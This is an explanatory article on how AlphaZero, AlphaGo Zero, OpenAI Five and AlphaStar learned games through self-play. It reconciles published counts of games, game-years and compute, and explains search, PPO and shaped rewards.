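# Superhuman game play from millions of self-play games: AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar measured against a human career

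## What is compared, and how a program learns from playing itself

AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are programs that learned to play games at or near the level of the best human players, and sometimes well above it, mostly by playing against themselves. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built AlphaZero for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) in 2017, and AlphaStar for the video game StarCraft II over the next two years. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, built OpenAI Five for the video game Dota 2, and the program beat the reigning world champions in April 2019.

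All three needed far more practice than any person gets. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess. OpenAI (2019) reports that OpenAI Five practiced for about 45,000 years of Dota 2. These are game-years, the total playing time of all games at the speed people play, regardless of how long the computers took. AlphaStar trained as a population of agents, and in the version described in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), each agent played for up to 200 game-years. A human professional's career lasts a few decades, and much of that time is spent asleep. Someone who played ten games of chess every day for fifty years would play about 180,000 games, and AlphaZero's total is roughly 240 times that.

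The gap matters outside games because people disagree about whether present methods can produce dangerous AI systems. Sceptics point to how much data the methods need, and others usually reply by pointing to these victories, so both sides use the same training runs as evidence. OpenAI conceded part of the sceptics' case on the day it announced its win, saying that the power of its methods comes "at the cost of massive amounts of experience", which can be impractical outside a game or a simulation.

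### Learning from the score

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, without a teacher to supply the right move. It tries something, eventually receives a score, and changes its behaviour to score higher. In these games, the score is mainly for winning or losing. In self-play, the program's opponent is a copy of itself or an earlier version.

Noughts and crosses is small enough to work through this process on paper. Suppose the program keeps a table with one number for every position, which forecasts the result on a scale where +1 is a win for Crosses, −1 is a win for Noughts and 0 is a draw. At first every unfinished position has a 0, because the program starts with only the rules. It plays both sides, picking the move that leads to the highest number for Crosses and the lowest for Noughts, and it breaks ties at random. Occasionally it makes a random move instead,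 because otherwise it might never revisit a position that it underrated early on.

The first game is therefore pure chance. Say that Noughts fails to block a row of two and Crosses completes it. The final position scores +1. The program then works backwards through the game and shifts each position's number a small part of the way towards the number of the position that followed:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

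V(s) is the number for position s, s′ is the next position, and α is the step size, say 0.1. The number for the position just before the winning move rises from 0 to 0.1, and the number for the position before that rises from 0 to 0.01. These small changes are enough to alter the next game. If Noughts faces the same open row again, the bad move now leads to a position worth 0.1, while the alternatives still lead to positions worth 0, so the program plays one of the alternatives.

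The program may well choose another losing move. With two crosses and one nought on the board, six squares are free and only one of them blocks, so the program may have to lose with each of the other five before it learns to prefer the block. It then has to learn to block a row on the other side of the board from scratch. The method is attractive because nobody has to write a rule about blocking, but a child who loses that way once or twice will usually start watching for rows of two everywhere.

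That is a difference in sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. Experience here means the games, moves or hours of play from which it learns. Sample efficiency is separate from final strength, and the program with the table will still end up playing noughts and crosses perfectly well. It is also separate from clock time. AlphaZero played its 44 million games of chess in nine hours because thousands of chips were playing at once.

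### From a table to a network

The numbers in the table are value estimates, which predict the result from the current position. A policy gives each possible move a probability. The example uses a simple fixed policy, which is to choose the move with the best number but occasionally pick one at random. The large programs learn a policy alongside the value estimate. AlphaZero's network outputs both for any position, and a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, uses them to decide which lines to explore.

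A table works for noughts and crosses because the game has only 5,478 legal positions. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) estimates that backgammon has more than 10^20, and no program will ever visit more than a tiny fraction of them. The large programs therefore replace the table with a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers (about 159 million in OpenAI Five) that computes an answer for any position, including positions the program has never seen. Adjusting the formula after one game also changes its output for similar positions, so a lesson about one open row can carry over to others. How much practice a program needs depends on how far lessons carry over and how many examples that takes.

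The long wait for a result makes learning harder. A program that wins after 80 moves has to work out which of them contributed to the win, and a Dota 2 game involves thousands of decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes adding smaller rewards along the way, for things such as collecting resources, which OpenAI's team considered important for successful training. The scoring rule therefore included some human knowledge of the game.

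Tesauro warned that in a game without dice, a program trained by self-play can explore only a narrow part of the game and settle on a horrible strategy that works well enough against itself. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes another problem, in which A defeats B and B defeats C, but A loses to C. A program that trains only against its latest opponent can cycle through such strategies indefinitely. To counter these problems, OpenAI Five played a fifth of its games against older versions of itself, and AlphaStar used a league of current and past agents that trained against one another, including some whose only job was to find weaknesses in the rest. These methods require extra games.

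Self-play requires a simulator, software that applies the game's rules so that games can run without people or a physical world. A chess simulator is a small program, and AlphaZero used perfect knowledge of the rules both to play its games and to look ahead within them. OpenAI Five's simulator was the commercial game Dota 2 itself, whose logic fills hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Tesauro noted early on that a learner can generate practically unlimited experience inside a simulated game, whereas a learner in a financial market might have only a fixed stock of historical data.

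### Ratings

A rating is a number for playing strength whose differences predict who wins how often. Chess uses the Elo scale, on which player A's expected score against player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

with A and B standing for the two ratings and a draw counting as half a win. Equal players score 50% each, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with *e* where the usual version has 10, which taken literally would turn that 91% into 73%.) They also caution that top-level chess produces so many draws that it squeezes the scale, so a modest lead in chess can hide a larger difference in strength than the same lead in Go.

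OpenAI rated its agents with TrueSkill, on a scale where a player who moves at random has 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. StarCraft II's online service gives every player a match-making rating (MMR) and pairs people of similar strength. All these scales are relative, so a program that has played only versions of itself can have a precise rating that doesn't show how well it would do against people. Comparing it with people requires games against opponents of known strength.

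### The four games

Chess is a game for two players who take turns on a board of 64 squares, with every piece visible to both. A game usually lasts about 80 moves, counting both sides, and a player typically has around 35 legal moves on each turn.

Go has simpler rules than chess and a larger board. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, each trying to surround more territory than the other, and both see the whole board, as in chess. A game lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 choices at each. Multiplying the choices together gives roughly 10^123 possible games of chess and 10^360 of Go, so AlphaZero's 44 million practice games covered only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

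In Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, two teams of five play against each other for about 45 minutes. Each player controls one hero, and the first team to destroy the main building in the enemy's base wins. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so it must guess at the rest. OpenAI Five made around 20,000 decisions per game, each time choosing among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions.

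StarCraft II, from Blizzard Entertainment, is a war game that professionals usually play one against one. Each player gathers resources, builds bases and commands up to hundreds of units in real time, and has to send scouts to find out what the opponent is doing. Vinyals and colleagues describe games of about ten minutes with thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10^26 possibilities, though DeepMind notes that a game can last up to an hour.

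The figures for the video games somewhat overstate their difficulty. Most of those 10^26 options are trivial variants of one another, such as sending the same unit to a slightly different spot, whereas the choice between two neighbouring moves in Go can decide a game. Hidden information is a more meaningful difference, because looking ahead cannot reveal an army the opponent has kept out of sight.

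### Backgammon, and Go with human teachers

Self-play is older than any of these programs. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used it to learn backgammon, starting from random play so poor that games could last thousands of moves, where people need 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board had reached a strong intermediate level, on a par with an earlier program of his that had learned from expert games. Tesauro then added some hand-made measures of expert concepts, and version 2.1, trained on 1.5 million games, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, judged its feel for complicated positions far better than his own and noted that it could play many more games than a human can. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016, relied more on human play.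 *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) recounts that it first studied human games and only then improved by playing itself. The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* puts the number of expert moves it studied at 30 million. Its successor AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, and AlphaZero extended the same approach to chess and shogi. AlphaStar again started from human play, using recorded games of StarCraft II players.

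### How to judge the result

A fair judgement starts with counting how much the programs and people have played. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero have published totals of games, OpenAI Five has a total in game-years, and AlphaStar has game-years for each agent in a whole league, so each count needs its own working. The human total has to be estimated, because few players log a lifetime of practice. The two sides can then be compared in games, moves or hours. A fair judgement also requires knowing how centuries of play fitted into days or months, what the computing cost, and under what conditions people lost. It helps to know, too, how much retraining the programs need when the rules change, and which tasks outside games anyone could simulate well enough for practice on this scale. How much the wins prove about learners that need so much practice depends on all of these answers.

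## Counting the games behind AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind published the total number of training games for both AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. These totals come from several training runs, and writers often combine the number of games from one run with the hours from another. What happens within each game also matters, because both programs examine hundreds of positions before each practice move and learn from that examination as well as from the result.

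### How a game becomes a lesson

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described the training loop that AlphaZero later used almost unchanged. The loop starts with a neural network whose adjustable numbers, written θ, are random. Given a position, the network outputs a policy p and a value estimate v, which runs from −1 to +1 from the viewpoint of the player about to move.

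The program doesn't play straight from p. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations. AlphaZero does this in 800 small steps per move during training, and DeepMind calls each step a simulation. A simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at every fork taking the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + k · P(a) · √(total visits at this fork) / (1 + N(a))

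Q(a) is the average value that earlier simulations found beneath the move, P(a) is the probability the network gave it, N(a) is the number of earlier visits, and k sets how much the search explores. The search tries high-probability moves early, but a move's bonus shrinks with each visit, so the search soon favors other moves over one that keeps leading to bad positions. When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program averages that value into every move on the path to it.

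After 800 simulations, each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability, and π is the list of these probabilities. The program picks its practice move at random according to π, and it adds noise to the search so that it sometimes tries moves the network rates poorly. It plays both sides this way until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

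Every position in the game now comes with two corrections, the search's opinion of the moves (π) and the eventual result (z). Training adjusts θ to make this quantity smaller:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows when the forecast was wrong. The second grows when the network gave low probability to moves that the search favoured. The last term, scaled by a small constant c, discourages extreme values in θ, which helps prevent the network from memorising particular games.

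Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and forecasts +0.2. The search spends 100 of its 800 visits on the first move, 660 on the second and 40 on the third, so π is 12.5%, 82.5% and 5%. The player goes on to win. The forecast contributes (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 to the loss, and the move probabilities contribute about 1.17. If the network had matched the search, the move probabilities would have contributed 0.57, the minimum for this π. Training therefore shifts probability towards the second move and raises the forecast for positions like this one.

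### Why the search makes each game worth more

The noughts-and-crosses program of the previous section learned only from results, so it might have to lose with each of five bad moves before it preferred the one that blocks. A program with a search can find the block during a single game and learn it without having to lose a real one. Some simulations try a bad move, further simulations find the reply that completes the row, and the rules score that position as a loss. Visits concentrate on the blocking square well before the 800 simulations run out, and training then shifts the network towards blocking.

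AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules of the game to work out the consequences of moves that neither side played. This also gives the network more to learn from in each game. A chess game of 80 moves yields only one result to spread over 80 decisions, but the search adds a complete set of improved move probabilities for each of the 80 positions.

Silver and colleagues measured how much stronger the search makes the player. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, slightly below the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui. With the search, it was rated 5,185. The program had five seconds a move in that test and only about 0.4 in training, so the search probably added less strength in practice games. Still, the network always had a stronger player to imitate, and each time it improved,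 the search built on it improved too. The results of practice games also became more informative as play improved, because a forecast based on games between good players is a better guide to a position than one based on games full of blunders.

### AlphaGo Zero's two runs

AlphaGo Zero's first published run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations per move, twice as many as AlphaZero used. The resulting program won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A second run, also starting from random play but with a network about twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. That program beat AlphaGo Master, a later version that used human games. In their public account, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the program accumulated "thousands of years of human knowledge" in a few days.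 The phrase refers to what people had learned about Go over the centuries, not to the number of years it would take to play the games.

Silver and colleagues printed sample games from the three-day run that show the program's skill at different stages. If the games accrued evenly, it had played about 200,000 after three hours, when it went greedily after captures, much as a human beginner does. After 19 hours, or about 1.3 million games, it had the fundamentals of life and death (which groups of stones can survive), influence and territory. It overtook AlphaGo Lee at 36 hours, after about 2.5 million games. Plaat follows the same progress through the joseki, the standard corner openings, which the program worked out from beginner level upwards. Unlike human players, who meet ladders (long capturing sequences) in their first lessons, the program learned them much later in training.

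McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined AlphaZero's network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They found that the value of the pieces dominated the network's forecasts early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only relatively late.

The 4.9 million games are the total for one successful run, and DeepMind used more during development. The team tuned the search settings with a network from a preliminary run. During the three-day run, a separate process also tested a new version of the network after every 1,000 training steps, in 400 games against the best version so far, or about 280,000 games in all. The total probably excludes these games, since they were used to choose the best network and not to train it. Including them would add only about 6%, but the preliminary run could have added much more.

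Tian, Ma and Zitnick (2019), at Facebook AI Research, rebuilt the method as ELF OpenGo and trained it on 20 million self-play games, a total of the same order as DeepMind's.

A common mistake is to combine training games with the hardware used for matches. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* credits AlphaGo Zero with "only 4 processing units" and 4.9 million games in three days. The finished program ran on those four chips when it played AlphaGo Lee, but they can't have produced the training games at the published speed. At 0.4 seconds a move and 150 moves a game, 4.9 million games played one after another would take more than nine years, so the training run must have played over a thousand games at a time.

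### AlphaZero, and a Go figure that changed

For their 2017 preprint on AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, each for 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions per step. Training used 44 million self-play games over 9 hours for chess, 24 million over 12 hours for shogi, and 21 million over 34 hours for Go. The self-play ran on 5,000 of Google's first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), chips made for neural networks, and 64 newer TPUs trained the networks.

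A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the work in *Science* as *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. The chess and shogi runs took as long as before, but the Go run now lasted 13 days. Hiroshi Yamashita compared the supplementary tables of the two versions in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018* (2019), a post to a mailing list for Go programmers. He found that the number of Go games had risen from 21 million to 140 million, while the thinking time and the number of training steps had not changed, and he asked whether this was a typo.

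The two versions of the AlphaZero paper give different counts of Go games, 21 million and 140 million, but both are probably right because each fits the training time reported with it. If each of the 5,000 chips chose one move at a time, at the published 200 milliseconds per Go move, they would choose about 3.1 billion moves in 34 hours, or 146 per game for 21 million games. In 13 days they would choose about 28 billion, or 200 per game for 140 million. Both are believable lengths for a game of Go. The same calculation gives 92 moves per game for chess and 113 for shogi. Match play also supports the assumption about the chips. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second on four TPUs, or 20,000 per chip, which is the rate needed to run 800 simulations in the 40 milliseconds allowed for a chess move in training.

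DeepMind seems to have trained AlphaZero on Go twice with different settings, using 21 million games in the preprint's run and 140 million in the *Science* run. AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 165,000 steps and 8 hours in the preprint, but after 74,000 steps and 30 hours in *Science*. The preprint's claim of superhuman play "within 24 hours" in all three games is therefore out of date for Go, and the *Science* abstract omits it. Anyone citing AlphaZero's Go total should say which version it comes from.

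### Games until the program passed its rival

The totals above count games through the end of training, well after the program overtook its reference opponent. In chess, AlphaZero passed Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. If games accrued evenly, it had played about 19 million of its 44 million games by then. Estimating from training time, 4 of 9 hours, gives nearly the same number.

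| Run | Games in the whole run | Training time | Rival, and when the program passed it | Estimated games by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 4.9 million | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee, 36 hours | 2.5 million |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 29 million | 40 days | – | – |
| AlphaZero chess (2017 and 2018) | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish, 4 hours | 19 million |
| AlphaZero shogi (2017 and 2018) | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo, about 2 hours | 4 million |
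| AlphaZero Go, 2017 preprint | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Lee, 8 hours | 5 million |
| AlphaZero Go, 2018 *Science* paper | 140 million | 13 days | AlphaGo Lee, 30 hours | 14 million |

The last column assumes that games were about the same length throughout. Near-random players tend to take longer to finish a game, as TD-Gammon did in its early games, so the true figures may be somewhat lower. For AlphaZero, "passed" means only that it had a higher rating in games played at one second a move. The slow matches that made the news were played after training had finished.

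AlphaGo Lee is a better stand-in for a human champion than Stockfish. It had only recently beaten one of the best Go players in the world, so passing it is a fair marker of top human level. Chess programs such as Stockfish had been well ahead of people for years by 2017. AlphaZero must therefore have needed fewer than 19 million games to reach the level of the best human chess players, since it reached that level before Stockfish's, but the published counts don't show how many fewer.

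Buchner (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy*, confuses the number of games AlphaZero needed to pass Stockfish with the number in its full training run. He writes that AlphaZero needed about 20 million games and 4 hours to become superhuman, and about 44 million games and 9 hours to beat Stockfish. AlphaZero actually passed Stockfish at the 4-hour mark. The program that played the formal match had completed all 44 million games, but the results don't show that it needed them all to win.

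Buchner also describes FUSc#, a chess program from the Free University of Berlin that improved considerably after only 119 games. It used reinforcement learning to tune an evaluation formula that people had designed, and its rating peaked at about 2,000, roughly the level of a good club player. A count of games therefore means little unless we also know the strength the program reached and the knowledge it was given at the start.

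### Why the same rival took 2.5 million games or 14 million

The table lists three routes to the level of AlphaGo Lee, and the longest took almost six times as many games as the shortest. All three used nearly the same method, but the network learned more from each game in some than in others.

One difference between the two AlphaZero Go runs is the number of positions studied per game. A run of 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions each draws about 2.9 billion positions from the stock of recent games. That is 137 per game for the 21 million games in the preprint, or nearly every position in a game of 146 moves, but only about 20 out of 200 per game for the 140 million in the *Science* version. The later run therefore needed fewer than half as many training steps to pass AlphaGo Lee, but almost three times as many games. Taking only a few positions from each game helps because neighbouring positions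 differ by a single move, so the network learns much the same thing from each. For this reason, the chess run that McGrath and colleagues studied drew at most 30 positions from a game on average.

AlphaGo Zero trained on more positions per game than AlphaZero did. Its short run drew about 1.4 billion positions from 4.9 million games, or 290 per game. That is more than a Go game usually has, so it must have used many positions more than once. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, so AlphaGo Zero also trained on all eight versions of each position. AlphaZero didn't do this because chess and shogi lack that symmetry. AlphaGo Zero also ran 1,600 simulations per move, which gave it better training data but took twice as much computation.

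The totals of 44 million and 140 million games don't show how many games a program needs to learn chess or Go from nothing. DeepMind had thousands of chips producing games and little reason to limit the number. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, set out to make training more efficient and cut the computation fifty-fold with a program called KataGo.

AlphaZero wastes some of its practice by starting every game at move one. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes Go-Exploit, a variant that stores interesting positions and starts some practice games from them. Go-Exploit learned more than AlphaZero from the same amount of experience in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. It also makes counting games harder, since a game that begins partway through isn't comparable to a full one.

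### From games to moves, years and positions

At about 80 moves a game, AlphaZero's 44 million chess games contain about 3.5 billion moves. The chip-time calculation above gave 92 moves a game, for a total of about 4 billion.

Converting games into years requires assuming a human pace. At four hours a game, two people playing around the clock would need 176 million hours, or about 20,000 years, to play AlphaZero's chess games. The same pace is reasonable for Go, since Lee Sedol's match allowed each side two hours plus some overtime. At that pace, AlphaGo Zero's short run would take about 2,200 years and its long run 13,000. The AlphaZero Go run in the preprint would take 10,000 years, and the one in *Science* 64,000.

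These figures in years depend heavily on the pace of play. If the players finished a chess game in ten minutes, as people do online, the 44 million games would take about 840 years instead of 20,000. The number of games doesn't depend on pace, so it is a sounder basis for comparison, and any figure in years should come with its assumed hours per game.

Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) understates the number of moves when it describes AlphaGo Zero as learning from "a million random moves". At 150 moves a game, the short run's 4.9 million games contain more than 700 million moves, and only the earliest were close to random.

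The largest numbers come from counting the simulations in the program's searches. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each of 3.5 billion moves in its chess training, or about 2.8 trillion in total. Each simulation stops when it reaches a new position, usually long before the game would end, and the network's estimate of that position replaces the rest of the game. Silver and colleagues describe the search as "a series of simulated games of self-play", but a simulation is closer to a player thinking through a possible sequence of moves than to a full game.

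Whether searched positions count as experience is partly a matter of definition, but the same definition has to apply to people. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) estimate in *AlphaZero* that a grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision, against tens of thousands for AlphaZero in a match. In training, AlphaZero ran only 800 simulations per move, which is close to the grandmaster's range. If that estimate is about right, counting searched positions for both barely changes the ratio between them, and the gap in experience comes almost entirely from the number of games. Comparing the program's trillions of searched positions with the number of games a person has played would inflate the gap by a factor of tens of thousands.

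## Counting the play behind OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five never looked ahead, so there are no searched positions to count. At each decision, it picked an action at random according to its policy's probabilities. Looking ahead would have been slow. When OpenAI introduced the program in June 2018, it noted that Dota 2's code takes milliseconds to advance the game by one frame, while a chess or Go engine takes nanoseconds.

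OpenAI Five did not use search, so it learned less from each decision than AlphaZero did. AlphaZero's network could learn from the search's rating of every move, whereas OpenAI Five learned only from what happened after the one action it took.

### One network for five heroes

Berner and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each moment to the next. It needs this memory to account for enemy heroes who have walked out of view. The memory layer holds 84% of the network's roughly 159 million adjustable numbers.

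Five copies of this network play as a team, one for each hero. They receive nearly the same information, but each has its own memory and an extra input identifying its hero. All five share the same adjustable numbers, so a correction after one hero's mistake changes every player.

The network receives about 16,000 values 7.5 times a second, taken directly from the game's data, such as positions and health, rather than from the screen image. OpenAI's staff chose which values to include, which affected what the program could learn. An early version had no input for zones under shrapnel fire, which human players see on their screens. It learned to walk out of these zones because it could detect its health falling, but it didn't learn to avoid walking in.

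### Learning from one action at a time

The training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced as a simpler and more stable way to learn from trial and error. In OpenAI Five it worked roughly like this:

1. The current network plays a stretch of the game, about 34 seconds long, and the system records every observation, action and reward.
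2. For each action, the system adds up the rewards that followed and the network's forecast for the rest of the game, then subtracts what the network had forecast before the action. The difference is the action's advantage, which is positive if things went better than expected.
3. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, up to a limit on how far one round can move them.
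4. The updated network plays the next stretch.

The limit is PPO's main idea. For each action, training tries to increase

min( r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A )

where A is the advantage and r is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function replaces any r below 0.8 with 0.8 and any r above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose a hero retreats, an action the network had given a 10% chance, and the next half-minute goes better than forecast, for an advantage of +2. The expression starts at 2 and rises to 2.4 as the probability of retreating rises to 12%. Beyond 12% it stays at 2.4, so there is nothing more to gain. If the retreat had gone badly, the incentive to make it rarer would have run out at 8%.

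Without a limit on how much each update changes the policy, a few lucky results can ruin one that took a long time to learn. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it, which is worse than random behaviour.

The advantage of a single action is still a very noisy signal, since a sensible retreat may come just before a teammate's mistake. To reduce the noise, OpenAI averaged over one to three million moments of play for each adjustment. Training also needed a nearly constant supply of fresh play. In small-scale tests, Berner and colleagues found that using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of training. A run that used its data about six times seems to have stalled at a rating below 75, while a simple hand-written bot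 rates about 105. The team took this as a sign that their methods were sample-inefficient, which is a large part of why the totals below are so big.

OpenAI Five played the latest version of itself in 80% of its training games and older versions from a pool in the rest. After every ten rounds of training, the system added a copy of the current network to the pool. Each copy had a score that set its chance of selection. The score fell whenever the current network beat that copy, so the system gradually stopped choosing weak old versions.

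### What people supplied

The program started from random play and never studied recorded games, but people gave it a good deal of help. The largest piece was the shaped reward, meaning the reward for winning plus the smaller ones along the way, which OpenAI's team wrote at the start of the project and changed little afterwards. Winning earned each hero 5 points. Each unit of gold earned 0.006, so 1,000 gold was worth 6 points, and destroying one of the enemy's barracks also earned 6. Dying cost a hero 1 point. Three adjustments kept these sums from distorting play too badly:

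- The system subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, so that the two teams couldn't both profit from some arrangement.
- It shrank every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes of game time, because heroes earn far more late in a game. Forty minutes in, a barracks was worth only about 0.8 points, against 5 for the win.
- A setting called team spirit controlled how much of its own reward each hero shared with its teammates. Over the run OpenAI raised it from 0.3 to 1, at which point all five heroes received the same amount.

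The shaped reward greatly reduced the amount of play needed for training. When OpenAI rewarded its earlier one-on-one Dota 2 bot only for winning or losing, training ran about ten times slower and reached semi-professional level, below the best version. Berner and colleagues later tested win-or-lose rewards with five heroes at small scale. The program comfortably beat the hand-written bot, but needed much more play to do so than with the shaped reward. Nobody ran the experiment at full scale, so it's unclear whether win-or-lose rewards alone could have produced a champion. If the tenfold slowdown carried over, training would have taken hundreds of thousands of game-years.

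While debugging, a member of the team set 128 of the network's parameters to zero and found that the altered program beat the original about 55% of the time. Training had missed this improvement, probably because the shaped reward also counted things other than winning, and the change raised the chance of winning while leaving that reward about the same.

Later work on another game needed less help. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. They rewarded only wins and losses, and the program played only its current self. After seven days of training on four graphics chips (GPUs), it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. They had to start training with the two players' bases only a few squares apart, because a random player almost never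 finds a distant base and so never learns what winning is. Generals.io is also far smaller than Dota 2, with a grid of at most 23 by 23 squares. The result makes OpenAI's reward look less essential in principle, but it doesn't show that a program could learn Dota 2 without it.

OpenAI Five also left several parts of the game to hand-written scripts. These decided which items each hero bought, which items it kept at hand, and the order in which it improved its abilities. They also ran the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. In training, the system varied the shopping lists at random, drawing replacements from the items people usually buy for each hero. This was its only use of data from human games. After the program lost both its matches at The International, the Dota 2 world championship, in August 2018, OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) listed removing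 the last scripted logic among the next steps. That December, the team let the program decide when to pay to bring a dead hero back early, but the scripts for items, abilities and the courier were still there when it beat the champions.

People also shaped the practice games. OpenAI's first agent, built in March 2017, beat other bots but was confused by human opponents. It began to beat people only after the team randomised properties such as the heroes' health and speed during training. The team also set the health of Roshan, a powerful monster that players can fight for a reward, at random between zero and full. Otherwise the heroes, who couldn't kill it early in training, would have learned never to go near it.

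Even choosing heroes before a match needed no separate practice. The network had learned to predict the winner, so OpenAI computed its prediction for all 4,900,896 pairings of teams that could be formed from the 17 heroes it played, and a small search program used those predictions to choose heroes. OpenAI Five used look-ahead search only for this step.

A human player also has to learn all of this, including what to buy and when. OpenAI Five therefore learned a large part of Dota 2 from its game-years of play, but not the whole game.

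### From 180 years a day to 45,000 years

In June 2018 OpenAI Five was playing about 180 years of Dota 2 a day, or about 900 if each hero counts separately. The second figure counts five heroes per game, although a game has ten and the program usually played both sides. Game-years, which count each game's length once, avoid this ambiguity and are better for comparison with people, since a person controls one hero for each hour of play. They overstate the program's efficiency, however, because it learned from at least five heroes' experience in every hour of play.

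By The International that August, the program had played about 10,000 game-years, according to OpenAI's announcement of the program's victory the following April. That fits the earlier rate of 180 years a day. Berner and colleagues date the start of the run to 30 June, 53 days before the first match, which gives about 9,500 years at that rate.

The announcement gives the final total as about 45,000 years of play over ten months, an average of 250 years a day. That average counts only days of training. According to the paper, the program trained for only 180 days in those ten months because of restarts and reversions to earlier versions, and 250 × 180 = 45,000. Over all of the ten months, about 300 days, the average would be 150 years a day.

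The 45,000 years of play come to about 394 million hours, or some 525 million games at 45 minutes each. That is about twelve times the number AlphaZero played in its chess run. The number of games is less certain than the number of years because it depends on how long the games lasted. The two games against the world champions took 38 and 21 minutes, and if training games typically took half an hour, the total would be closer to 790 million.

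The published training settings allow a rough check of these totals. In June 2018, the program trained on about 60 batches a minute, each with about a million observations, and made 7.5 observations per second of play. That comes to about 380 years of play a day, roughly twice the 180 that OpenAI reported, which makes sense if each observation is one team's view and the system learned from both teams in each game. For the whole run up to 5 April 2019, the number of training steps and the range of batch sizes give between 29,000 and 94,000 years. The range is wide because OpenAI kept changing the batch size, so the check shows only that 45,000 is the right order of magnitude.

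The total also excludes practice from earlier versions of the program, small-scale experiments and the one-on-one bot, because the count starts from the last time OpenAI restarted training from scratch.

### 800 petaflop/s-days, or 770

A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 calculations a second for a whole day, or nearly 10^20 calculations. The April 2019 announcement put OpenAI Five's training at 800 petaflop/s-days, while the paper gives 770 ± 50. The figures differ mostly because of their dates. The paper's figure runs up to the match on 13 April, and the announcement came out on 15 April. The paper also gives a total of 820 ± 50 by 22 April, when OpenAI switched the program off. The announced figure of 800 lies within both ranges.

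The figure of 800 petaflop/s-days counts only computing by the chips that adjusted the network, which made up about 30% of the cost of training. Another 30% went on the chips that chose the actions in practice games, 30% on the processors that ran the games, and the rest on overheads.

OpenAI (2018) now gives 11 petaflop/s-days for the version of 6 June 2018 and 35 for the version of 5 August, after OpenAI revised both figures in April 2019. Commentary from the time still gives the original August estimate of 190.

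### What the extra experience bought

OpenAI continued the same training run after its losses at The International in August. The version that later beat the reigning world champions won 99.9% of its games against the August version, which would be a lead of about 1,200 Elo points. Results against people also improved with more play. The program lost to professionals after about 10,000 game-years and beat the world champions after about 45,000.

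The 99.9% is probably too high as a measure of the improvement. OpenAI pointed out that the games used the current patch, while the 2018 version had learned an older one with different items and a different map. OpenAI had no other way to compare the two versions. The newer version may also have had practice at beating the older one, which was its ancestor and so had probably been in its pool of past opponents.

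The two versions differed in more than experience. OpenAI attributed the turnaround to eight times as much training compute, but the number of game-years grew only four and a half times. This is partly because, three days after the second defeat, the team enlarged the network from about 44 million adjustable numbers to 157 million, so learning from each game-year took more compute. The team also gave the program new information about the game and control over more decisions. Because the extra practice and the larger network came together, we can't tell from the win rate how much each contributed.

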